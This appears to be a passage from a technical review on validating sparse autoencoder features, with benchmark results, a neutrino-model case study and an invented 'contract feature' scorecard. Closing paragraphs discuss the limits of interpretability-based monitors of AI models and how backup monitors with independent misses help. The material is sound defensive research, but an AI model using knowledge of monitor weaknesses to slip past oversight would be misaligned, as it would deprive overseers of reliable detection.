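| Reconstruction | Human judgement | Low error doesn't require true descriptions | Zhang and Turner's text autoencoder reached 0.68 explained variance with 99.3% implausible claims |
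| Reconstruction | Causality | One direction can stand for two opposite features, but its encoder detects only one | In Bal's good dictionary, 2 of 22 recovered features had a match that never fired |
| Reconstruction | Robustness | More active features lower the error but create near ties at the cut-off | Rare GPT-2 features survived paraphrase 64.5% of the time at k = 32 and 49.7% at k = 128 |
| Monosemanticity | Human judgement | A clean feature can have a wrong label | A feature for proline had a label that mentioned only structural boundaries |
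| Monosemanticity | Causality | Some features detect a concept without promoting related words | Steering with a feature for "primary" had almost no related effect |
| Monosemanticity | Robustness | Training runs divide up the activations differently | A clear feature for country names in court citations had no match in another run |
| Human judgement | Causality | Labels usually describe inputs, not effects | Neurons that OpenAI labelled lacked influence on the labelled concepts |
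| Human judgement | Robustness | Readers see only passages on which the feature fires | 82 of 1,347 features with high scores fired on half or fewer of their similar texts |
| Causality | Robustness | A group can carry a concept that no member matches | Dictionaries tied to random directions kept most of the gain in causal editing |

The pairs can come apart in the other direction too, as with Matryoshka SAEs, which separated concepts best despite slightly worse reconstruction.

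### Influential features that do not recur

Delisle and Tan found that, in models with a very dominant direction, the features with the largest causal effects were less reproducible than randomly chosen features. They ranked features by how much the model's loss rose after ablation, then looked for each one in SAEs trained from other seeds. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

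Their explanation is similar to the rotated dictionary. Several features, each partly aligned with the dominant direction, together reconstruct it while their other components cancel. Each run finds a different set of such features, and ablating one does damage because the remaining components no longer cancel. In four models, removing only the part of a feature's contribution outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole feature.

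They also added an L1 penalty to the TopK loss for GPT-2, which should favour well-aligned features for the same reason it favours the unrotated dictionary. The share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. Partly aligned features still made up 73% of the top 50, but they now mostly recurred. The simplest version of the explanation would suggest that a single aligned feature would dominate instead.

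With the dominant direction removed before training and added back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. The ten most important features then recurred 1.4 to 2 times as often as the average feature. Causally important features are therefore more reproducible than average once this distortion is removed.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on both detection and steering, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from existing labels of SAE features and had a language model write passages that contained them. For steering, another language model rated the steered model's answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,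 so one poor rating lowers it sharply.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The linear classifier was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE features. Choosing the SAE feature that best detected each concept, instead of the one with the matching label, greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. The improvement in detection also shows that many labels were poor, since the same dictionary often contained a much better detector of the labelled concept.

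A direction that detects a concept well can be a poor direction for steering. Suppose a concept of strength c affects only the first entry of a vector x, while unrelated noise n affects both entries, so that x = (c + n, n). The direction (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly, because its dot product with x is exactly c. But steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second entry, which the concept does not affect. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) cite this problem in *Steering LLMs?* as a reason to treat a feature's decoder direction, rather than its encoder direction, as its representation of a concept.

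Their paper is a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. They labelled features by comparing when the features fired with the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these labelled features worked about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, had in *AxBench*. It still worked less well than prompting. The procedure also required features to have a minimum output score, Arad and colleagues' measure of causal effect, but dropping this requirement made only a modest difference. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing features by when they fired.

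The comparison with LoRA somewhat favors SAEs because the two studies used different concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because they were simpler. But steering mostly caught up with prompting in how well the answers included the concept, so easier concepts can't be the whole explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen also write that *AxBench* used one steering strength for all features, whereas Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept, so a difference in tuning may explain little of the improvement.

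### SAE features against ordinary classifiers

If learned features correspond to a model's concepts, a classifier trained on them might need less data or generalise better than one trained on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets. Their SAE classifiers used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these with five ordinary methods trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

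"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" simulates a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one with the best validation score and applies it to test data. Adding SAE classifiers to the options changed the choice on 14 of the 113 datasets and slightly lowered average test performance. It also did not help when data was scarce or unbalanced. In a direct comparison with logistic regression, SAE classifiers were no better when some training labels were wrong, and often worse when the test data came from a different distribution.

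Human judgement did little to reduce the loss in performance on new distributions. A language model ranked the features by how relevant their labels seemed, and the team dropped those that looked spurious. This raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two datasets, much less than the change in distribution had lowered it. The living-room feature failed even though its label was relevant.

Some apparent failures came from inaccurate feature labels or errors in the data. A feature labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" detected Italian places with an AUC of 0.989. Another, for ungrammatical sentences, had an AUC of only 0.76 on a standard dataset, but a panel of three language models judged 25% of that dataset's labels to be wrong. The feature beat logistic regression on those examples. That comparison favours the feature, because the regression had learned from the faulty labels,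 but it shows that labelling errors in a dataset can cause a mediocre detection score.

Results from 2026 mostly support the original conclusion:

- *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts on datasets left out of training. For Gemma-3-27B, the SAE classifier was right 76.2% of the time and the raw classifier 68.3%. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, raw activations did as well or better overall. Even on Gemma, 44% of the 50 most important SAE features were shortcuts.
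- *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) raised the standard that SAEs have to meet. On a subset of the 113 datasets, a newer classifier design beat the logistic regression baseline by 3.1 percentage points on average.
- The gap also appears in the artificial data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, so noise in the evaluation of language models can't explain all of it.
- *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a gap on images. A linear classifier reached an F1 of 0.998, and the best combinations of TopK features reached 0.897. The classifier had more supervision, which exaggerates the difference.

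However, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that ordinary classifiers and SAEs both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts.

### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (October 2025) tested whether more interpretable SAEs are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE with SAEBench's automated interpretability score and *AxBench*'s steering score, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

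The result was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Interpretability is therefore a weak guide even for choosing between SAEs.

The correlation also varied with the kind of SAE. It was strongest, at 0.54, for SAEs with about 50 active features. It was −0.22 for those with about 520 and −0.20 for one of the five designs, though neither value was statistically significant. Among SAEs of similar sparsity, the correlation averaged 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. Part of the overall correlation may therefore arise because greater sparsity improves both scores.

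Wang and colleagues then selected features by their effect on the model. They amplified each feature, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and tested subsets of the features with the largest changes. On Gemma-2-2B, the steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 when they selected features by output score. They reported an average improvement of 52.5% over output-score selection, but their average scores for the three models imply about 30%. They also kept the best subset for each SAE, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

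The correlation between interpretability and the percentage gain in steering score from this selection was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. The abstract presents this as evidence that interpretability and utility are unrelated among the best features, but the percentage gain doesn't measure how well a dictionary steers after selection. If a clear dictionary improves from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less clear one from 0.10 to 0.20, both gain 100%, so interpretability doesn't predict the gain, yet the clearer dictionary still steers twice as well. The result supports only the weaker claim that selection helps clear and unclear dictionaries about equally in percentage terms.

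### From many dictionaries to one feature

All of these correlations compare dictionaries. They can't tell a researcher whether the clearer of two features in the same dictionary will steer better. Suppose three dictionaries have two features each, with these interpretability and steering scores:

| Dictionary | Clearer feature | Less clear feature | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.2 |
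| B | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.4 |
| C | 1.0 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.6 |

The dictionaries' average clarity and steering scores are perfectly correlated, but within each dictionary the clearer feature steers worse. This can happen when something that affects the whole dictionary, such as its sparsity, improves both averages without linking clarity to steering in individual features.

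*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) includes a small test of individual features in which GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The SAE learned features that fired strongly when a particular name was the correct answer and weakly when it was the other name in the sentence. Across ten of these features, the correlation between this selectivity and the effect of ablation was −0.56. With so few features, that could be chance. Two extreme values also have a large influence on the result, and the rank correlation from the published figures is only −0.41. Still, there is no sign that ablating the most selective features had the largest effect.

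Ablating 15 of the features together left the model correct on 98% of the prompts. Barez and colleagues would say that these features have low necessity, which suggests that other features carry the same information. When the prompts were reworded, the features still fired strongly, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. This effect is the drop in the correct name's score relative to the other name's. A feature can therefore still be a reliable detector after losing much of its causal effect.

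A feature's average effect can hide large differences between contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated the same feature in up to 64 contexts and compared how the model's word scores changed. They studied features that helped change which country the model associated with a city, using three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, only 25 pushed the word scores in one consistent direction. About 19% had effects that varied within a few dimensions. The method could not classify 56%, and the exact counts depend on its thresholds.

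Some features do a job that requires their effect on the output to vary between prompts. In a task where the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to groups of words, ablating nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other, similarly active features left it at 93.6%. The first nine clearly mattered, but the right answer changed with every prompt, so a feature that helps to look it up can't always promote the same word. If steering such a feature on one prompt had no useful effect, that would be weak evidence that the feature is unimportant.

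### Where the checks agree

Agreement between checks is more convincing when researchers measure both on the same features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) did this for a driving model. The researchers turned a green light red or added a stop sign or pedestrian to images and recorded how each feature responded, then increased the same features directly. Features that responded more strongly to an edit also tended to increase braking more. The study looked only at the most responsive features, so it doesn't show how common such agreement is.

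How features are selected also affects how well the checks agree. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. The features whose directions best matched the classifier were often not the ones that drove the model's own answers. Selecting features by their activations as well as their directions found many more of the influential ones.

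*Look Before You Steer* found that the amount of steering a feature needed could be partly predicted from how crowded its direction was in the dictionary, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. In Qwen3-8B, crowding predicted only whether a feature would respond at all.

The link between a feature's firing and its effect on the model's output seems most dependable for features that represent a single token. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that ablating such a feature lowered its token's score across six language models and three SAE families. However, a token could depend heavily on its feature in one SAE family even when the feature for the same token was redundant in another. A researcher who switches to a new SAE for the same model therefore has to repeat the ablation.

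## Running the full set of checks on one feature

The order of the checks matters. Ablating a feature that never fires is a waste of effort, and nobody can set a fair threshold after seeing the result. A complete protocol for the contract feature would have eleven steps:

1. Write down the claim and its intended use.
2. Separate the data for finding, labelling and testing the feature.
3. Fix a threshold for every check.
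4. Check the dictionary's reconstruction.
5. Check that the feature fires when the concept is present.
6. Measure precision and recall.
7. Ask blinded judges about the feature and its label.
8. Intervene on the feature and on matched controls.
9. Repeat the checks on reworded text, on text from another source and in retrained dictionaries.
10. Compare the feature with random dictionaries and with a simple supervised probe.
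11. Correct for the number of features tried.

This list combines steps from several protocols, none of which includes all eleven. Most of it follows *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026), which covers steps 2, 3, 4 and 8, the retraining in step 9 and the probe in step 10. The screen for silent features comes from Bal, the blinded intruder questions from Paulo and Belrose, and the random dictionaries from Korznikov and colleagues. Step 11 comes from *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025), which adapted a statistical method from outside interpretability. The order, the written statement of use, the separate thresholds for precision and recall, and the combination of three kinds of repetition have no single source.

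### A claim that can fail

The label "contracts" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be "In English company filings, this feature fires on passages about contracts, and Gemma-2-2B uses it to predict contract language." This claim specifies the model, the kind of text, the concept and the output. To extend it to tenancy agreements, the researcher would need evidence from tenancy agreements.

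The researcher should write the intended use next to the claim because the use determines the thresholds. Suppose a company wants an alert whenever the model handles a contract. Missing a contract is a serious error, but a person can dismiss a false alarm in seconds. The researcher might therefore require 90% recall and accept 75% precision.

### Separate data

The best of many features nearly always looks better than it is. Suppose that all 73,728 features in a dictionary fire on a random 10% of passages. On 50 contracts, each feature would fire about five times on average. But the probability that a feature fires at least 15 times is about 0.00007, so about five features would do so by luck. A researcher searching for contract features would find these, but on 50 new contracts they would fire only about five times each.

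The labelling data should be separate too, because whoever writes the label may fit its wording to the details of those passages. For contracts, it is also safer to split the data by company than by passage, since a company often reuses the same clauses.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) selects features for reasoning relations in text with a rule that would also suit contracts:

advantage = share of target passages on which the feature fires − highest share for background text or any other relation

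Suppose one feature fires on 70% of contracts, 1% of ordinary text and 12% of statutes, which gives it an advantage of 58 points (70 minus 12). A feature that fires on 80% of contracts and 40% of statutes has an advantage of 40 points. The chosen feature also has to meet minimum requirements on separate confirmation data. After that, the feature and its firing cutoff stay fixed for all the held-out tests.

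Held-out data can still be too small. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) split 1,200 sequences into 60% for training the SAE, 20% for scoring features and 20% for testing them. The first search returned twelve "most selective" features whose top tokens occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for an intervention test. The study then required at least 60 occurrences. Sixty is still a low minimum for measuring recall. If the contract feature fires on 72% of 60 contracts, the 95% confidence interval is about ±11 percentage points, compared with about ±3 for 1,000 contracts.

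### Thresholds fixed beforehand

A threshold should come with a rule for uncertainty. One simple rule is that a feature passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval is on the right side of the threshold. An inconclusive result then counts as a failure until the researcher collects more data.

Fixing the measure in advance can reveal that the measure is bad. *HiPACE* (2026), a study of feature absorption, preregistered a measure that had a correlation of +0.41 where the theory predicted a negative one, because the size of each family of related words distorted it. The researchers developed a new measure on data set aside for discovery, froze the whole procedure before scoring any held-out family, and still reported the original failure. This is the right way to change a plan, because success on the held-out families would have meant little if the researchers had used those same families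 to develop the new measure.

Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so it helps to know whether a slightly different one would change whether the feature passes. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) counted how many features met its three criteria as the cutoffs moved from the 25th percentile of a reference distribution (lenient) to the 75th (strict). For a single feature, the equivalent is to report the measured result alongside the pass or fail.

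### From reconstruction to interventions

The reconstruction check comes early because its result affects how to interpret later failures. If the SAE loses much of the information the model needs, a poor dictionary could explain why an ablation has no effect. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which applies an SAE to a model of patients' disease histories, points out that high reconstruction error limits how faithfully the sparse code represents the model's activity but does not establish that individual features are uninformative.

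The screen for silent features needs only a few known examples. If the contract feature fires on none of 50 contracts, its recall is below 6% with 95% confidence, and the researcher can stop. A good direction match can't replace this screen. Across two dictionaries in Bal's toy model, closer matches tended to have more specific effects, but the correlation of 0.66 still allows for close matches that never fire.

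The number of matched controls limits how convincing an ablation result can be. If the contract feature is no different from its n controls, it has a 1 / (n + 1) chance of showing the largest effect. That chance is about 5% with 20 controls and 25% with three. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used three controls per feature, matched on mean activation, which may be enough for an average over many features but is not enough to judge a single feature.

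### Correcting for the number of features tried

If the researcher picks one feature using the discovery data and tests only that feature on new data, they don't need to correct for the 73,727 others, because the data used for selection and testing are separate. If they test ten features on the new data, the simplest correction is to divide the significance level by ten, from 0.05 to 0.005. The ten include any features the researcher dropped after seeing their test results.

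A different method is useful when the aim is a list of features. Enkhbayar used knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. Each copy has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but contains no extra information about the answer. The researcher trains a classifier on the originals and copies together, then compares their weights:

W = |weight of the original| − |weight of its copy|

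For a feature that adds nothing to the prediction, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%, the method selects every feature with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest value for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

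Enkhbayar applied this to 512 features of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and selected 129 features associated with positive or negative sentiment. At that threshold, at most 11 features can have had an equally strong negative value, because (1 + 11) / 129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 0.1.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations, but missing the threshold doesn't show that a feature has no signal. The 10% is an average over repetitions of the procedure, so more than 10% of this particular list may be false discoveries. The procedure builds its copies by assuming that activations follow a normal distribution, which is doubtful for features that are usually zero. The test covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, so it could easily have excluded one as rare as the contract feature.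 Even without these problems, the procedure would show only that features are associated with the labels.

### A real case from neutrino physics

In August 2026, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues ran one of the most complete validations so far. They studied PolarBERT, a model that uses the flashes of light a neutrino causes in the IceCube detector, under the Antarctic ice, to estimate where the neutrino came from. The concepts are physical measurements. For example, a "clean" event has few pulses with an auxiliary flag, which marks signals more likely to be noise.

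They divided a million simulated events into five sets: 75% for training the SAE, 10% for checking reconstruction, 7% for finding features, 6% for confirming them and 2% for interventions. They chose a dictionary of 1,024 features based only on reconstruction and sparsity, before looking at any concept. Replacing the model's activation with the reconstruction moved the estimated direction by only 0.65° on average, compared with 56° when they replaced it with the mean, so poor reconstruction can't explain the interventions that later had no effect.

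For the two main concepts, clean events and events dominated by auxiliary pulses, the paper lists the 13 leading candidates:

| Stage | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Association | AUC of at least 0.75 on the discovery data | 2 of 13 passed |
| Selectivity | AUC holds up among events with similar brightness, pulse counts and direction | Both passed, and a weaker feature qualified as "secondary" |
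| Confirmation | The same features still work on new events | Both passed, with AUCs of 0.91 and 0.84 |
| Causal effect on the estimated direction | At least 0.05°, and clearly more than 20 controls with similar firing rates | None of the three passed |
| Causal effect on the predicted error | At least 0.02 on a logarithmic scale, and clearly more than the controls | One feature passed in all four dictionaries, another in one of three |

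The team rejected nine of the other ten candidates and set the remaining one aside as "support only". Three of the nine failed the matching test, and the other six separated the events too weakly or fired too rarely.

The rejected features show why the matching was necessary. Clean events were 15.2 times as common among the strongest 1% of feature 946's activations as in the whole sample, and 15.4 times as common for feature 640, the best one. The two features look equally good if we check only their strongest activations. But feature 946's AUC was 0.60 before matching and 0.51 after, while feature 640's was 0.91 before and 0.82 after.

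The causal results depended on which output the team measured. Removing feature 640 changed the error in the estimated direction by 0.034°, about the same as removing unrelated features (0.024°). The team then trained a small network on the same activations to predict the size of this error. Removing feature 640 raised the predicted error by a factor of about 1.36. A causal claim about a feature therefore has to name the output.

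The "support only" feature had the opposite problem. It failed the selectivity test, yet removing it raised the direction error by 11° to 15°. A researcher who intervened only on features with a clear meaning would have missed it.

### What the neutrino study left out

The team didn't train random dictionaries, formally correct for searching 1,024 features, or have people judge the features. The missing correction probably matters least, because luck can't explain an AUC of 0.91 on a confirmation set of about 60,000 events. Human judgement also matters less than it would for text, since brightness and noise have numerical definitions.

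The lack of random dictionaries is a more serious gap, because without them we can't tell how much of each AUC came from training the SAE. A comparison with principal components partly fills this gap. The tenth component had an AUC of about 0.85 for both clean and auxiliary events. Feature 640 did better than that on clean events, but the auxiliary feature, with an AUC of 0.84, did not do better on auxiliary events. *TRAIL-UKB* included both random directions and principal components in its comparison, and its SAE had the lowest reconstruction error of the sparse methods.

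Replication was also uneven. A counterpart of feature 640 passed all the matching tests in three of four dictionaries trained from different seeds, but the auxiliary feature passed them only in the dictionary where the team first found it. When the team added auxiliary pulses to the inputs, the auxiliary feature rose and feature 640 fell, as expected. However, all the events came from simulations, so nobody yet knows whether these features work on real detector data.

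### Cost, and what a sample can answer

Some of the work is done only once per dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues report 12 hours per training run, so three partly random dictionaries and five retrained ones would take 96 hours, or four days, on one graphics processor. The same eight dictionaries can then be used to check every feature in the original dictionary. Measuring reconstruction takes a few thousand passages and no human time.

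The human checks are slow. If an intruder question takes 20 seconds, 50 questions about one feature take about 17 minutes. Checking all 73,728 features would take more than 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. A random sample of features is enough to support a claim about the whole dictionary. If 160 of 200 random features pass, the share of all features that would pass is probably between 74% and 86%.

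That sample would provide almost no evidence about the contract feature, which needs its own test. For this test, the researcher can sample passages instead, but a borderline result needs a larger sample. If the feature's precision is 80% in a sample of 200 firings, the interval runs from about 74% to 86%, and its lower end just misses a threshold of 75%. If precision is still 80% after the researcher reads all 900 firings, the interval narrows to between 77% and 83%, and the feature passes.

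The researcher can save the most time by stopping as soon as a feature fails a check. Running the encoder on 50 known contracts takes seconds, and a feature that fails this test doesn't need to go to judges. Retraining dictionaries can wait until the feature has passed the quicker checks, unless the retrained dictionaries already exist.

### The contract feature's scorecard

Suppose the researcher has now run everything on the contract feature, with thresholds chosen for the alert system. The numbers are invented, but each is plausible in light of the published results:

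| Check | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the model's loss with the dictionary in place | At most 0.25 | 0.20 | Pass |
| Fires on known contracts | At least 10 of 50 | 37 of 50 | Pass |
| Precision | 75% | 80% | Pass |
| Recall | 90% | 72% | Fail |
| Intruder detection, 50 questions | 60% | 78% | Pass |
| Label picks out the right passages, with statutes among the negatives | 70% | 81% | Pass |
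| Ablation | Larger effect than all 20 controls, specificity of at least 10 | Larger than all 20, specificity of 26 | Pass |
| Judge matches steered text to the label, from three texts | 60% | 44% | Fail |
| Still fires after a paraphrase | 90% | 84% | Fail |
| Drop in F1 on software licences and tenancy agreements | At most 10 points | 26 points | Fail |
| Close match in retrained dictionaries | At least 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Pass |
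| Lead in F1 over the best feature in a frozen dictionary | At least 10 points | 18 points | Pass |
| Gap in F1 to a linear probe | At most 10 points | 14 points | Fail |

When a check compares two scores, its threshold also has to exceed the smallest reliable difference between them. The researcher evaluated only the contract feature on the test data, so its results need no further correction. But anyone who reported only the eight checks that the feature passed would be selecting among checks, much as careless researchers select among features.

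The scorecard supports the narrow claim that, in English company filings, the feature fires mostly on passages about contracts, misses more than a quarter of them, and contributes to the model's prediction of contract words where it fires. It doesn't support calling this "the model's contract feature", because that name implies that the feature covers contracts in general, and it fails on paraphrases, on other sources and on many ordinary contracts.

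The researcher may be able to raise the recall. Suppose that 190 of the 280 missed contracts are leases, and that a separate lease feature fires on 180 of them. Together, the two features catch 900 of the 1,000 contracts, for a recall of 90%. However, the researcher found the lease feature by studying the test data, so the pair is a new candidate that needs to be tested on new passages. Its precision may be lower, since the lease feature will have false alarms of its own.

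### Which failures matter for which use

Low recall hardly matters for steering, because steering doesn't depend on the encoder, so a different feature might have poor recall and still steer well. The important failure is the 44%, which is above the 33% expected from guessing but means that most of the steered texts don't clearly relate to contracts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports an early result that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer. This could help researchers choose which features to test, but they would still have to check that the effect is specific.

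Explaining why the model produced a specific output requires causal evidence about that output. Suppose the model writes "tenant" in a filing, and someone wants to know why. The ablation result gives reason to suspect the contract feature, but that result is an average over many passages. The researcher should ablate the feature in this passage and see whether "tenant" becomes less likely. If the feature is inactive there, something else must explain the word.

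Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Text or a label that fits the behaviour is not enough to establish this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6, they checked their main findings with independent methods.

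Monitoring requires recall and robustness, and the contract feature fails on both. Even a perfect result on the ablation test would not make it suitable for monitoring. The linear probe is a better choice because it detects contracts more reliably and its performance drops less on new sources.

In the neutrino study, feature 640 is a validated feature that makes a poor detector. The team needed a score that ranks events so they could select the 20% with the most reliable direction estimates. Feature 640 fires on only about 14% of events, so it can't rank the rest. Selecting the brightest 20% reduced the median error from 51.3° to 20.2°. Selecting with the network trained to predict errors, which uses feature 640 along with much other information, reduced it to 3.2°.

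According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to serve as a primary line of defence. They face the same requirements as single SAE features. On monitoring in general, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new, with poorly understood efficacy and limits.

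An unreliable monitor can still be useful as a backup if its mistakes differ from those of the first monitor. Suppose the first monitor misses 10% of contracts and the contract feature misses 28%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.10 × 0.28 = 2.8%. If the feature misses every contract that the first monitor misses, together they still miss 10%, and adding the feature only produces 180 more false alarms. The researcher therefore needs to measure the feature's recall on the contracts that the first monitor misses.
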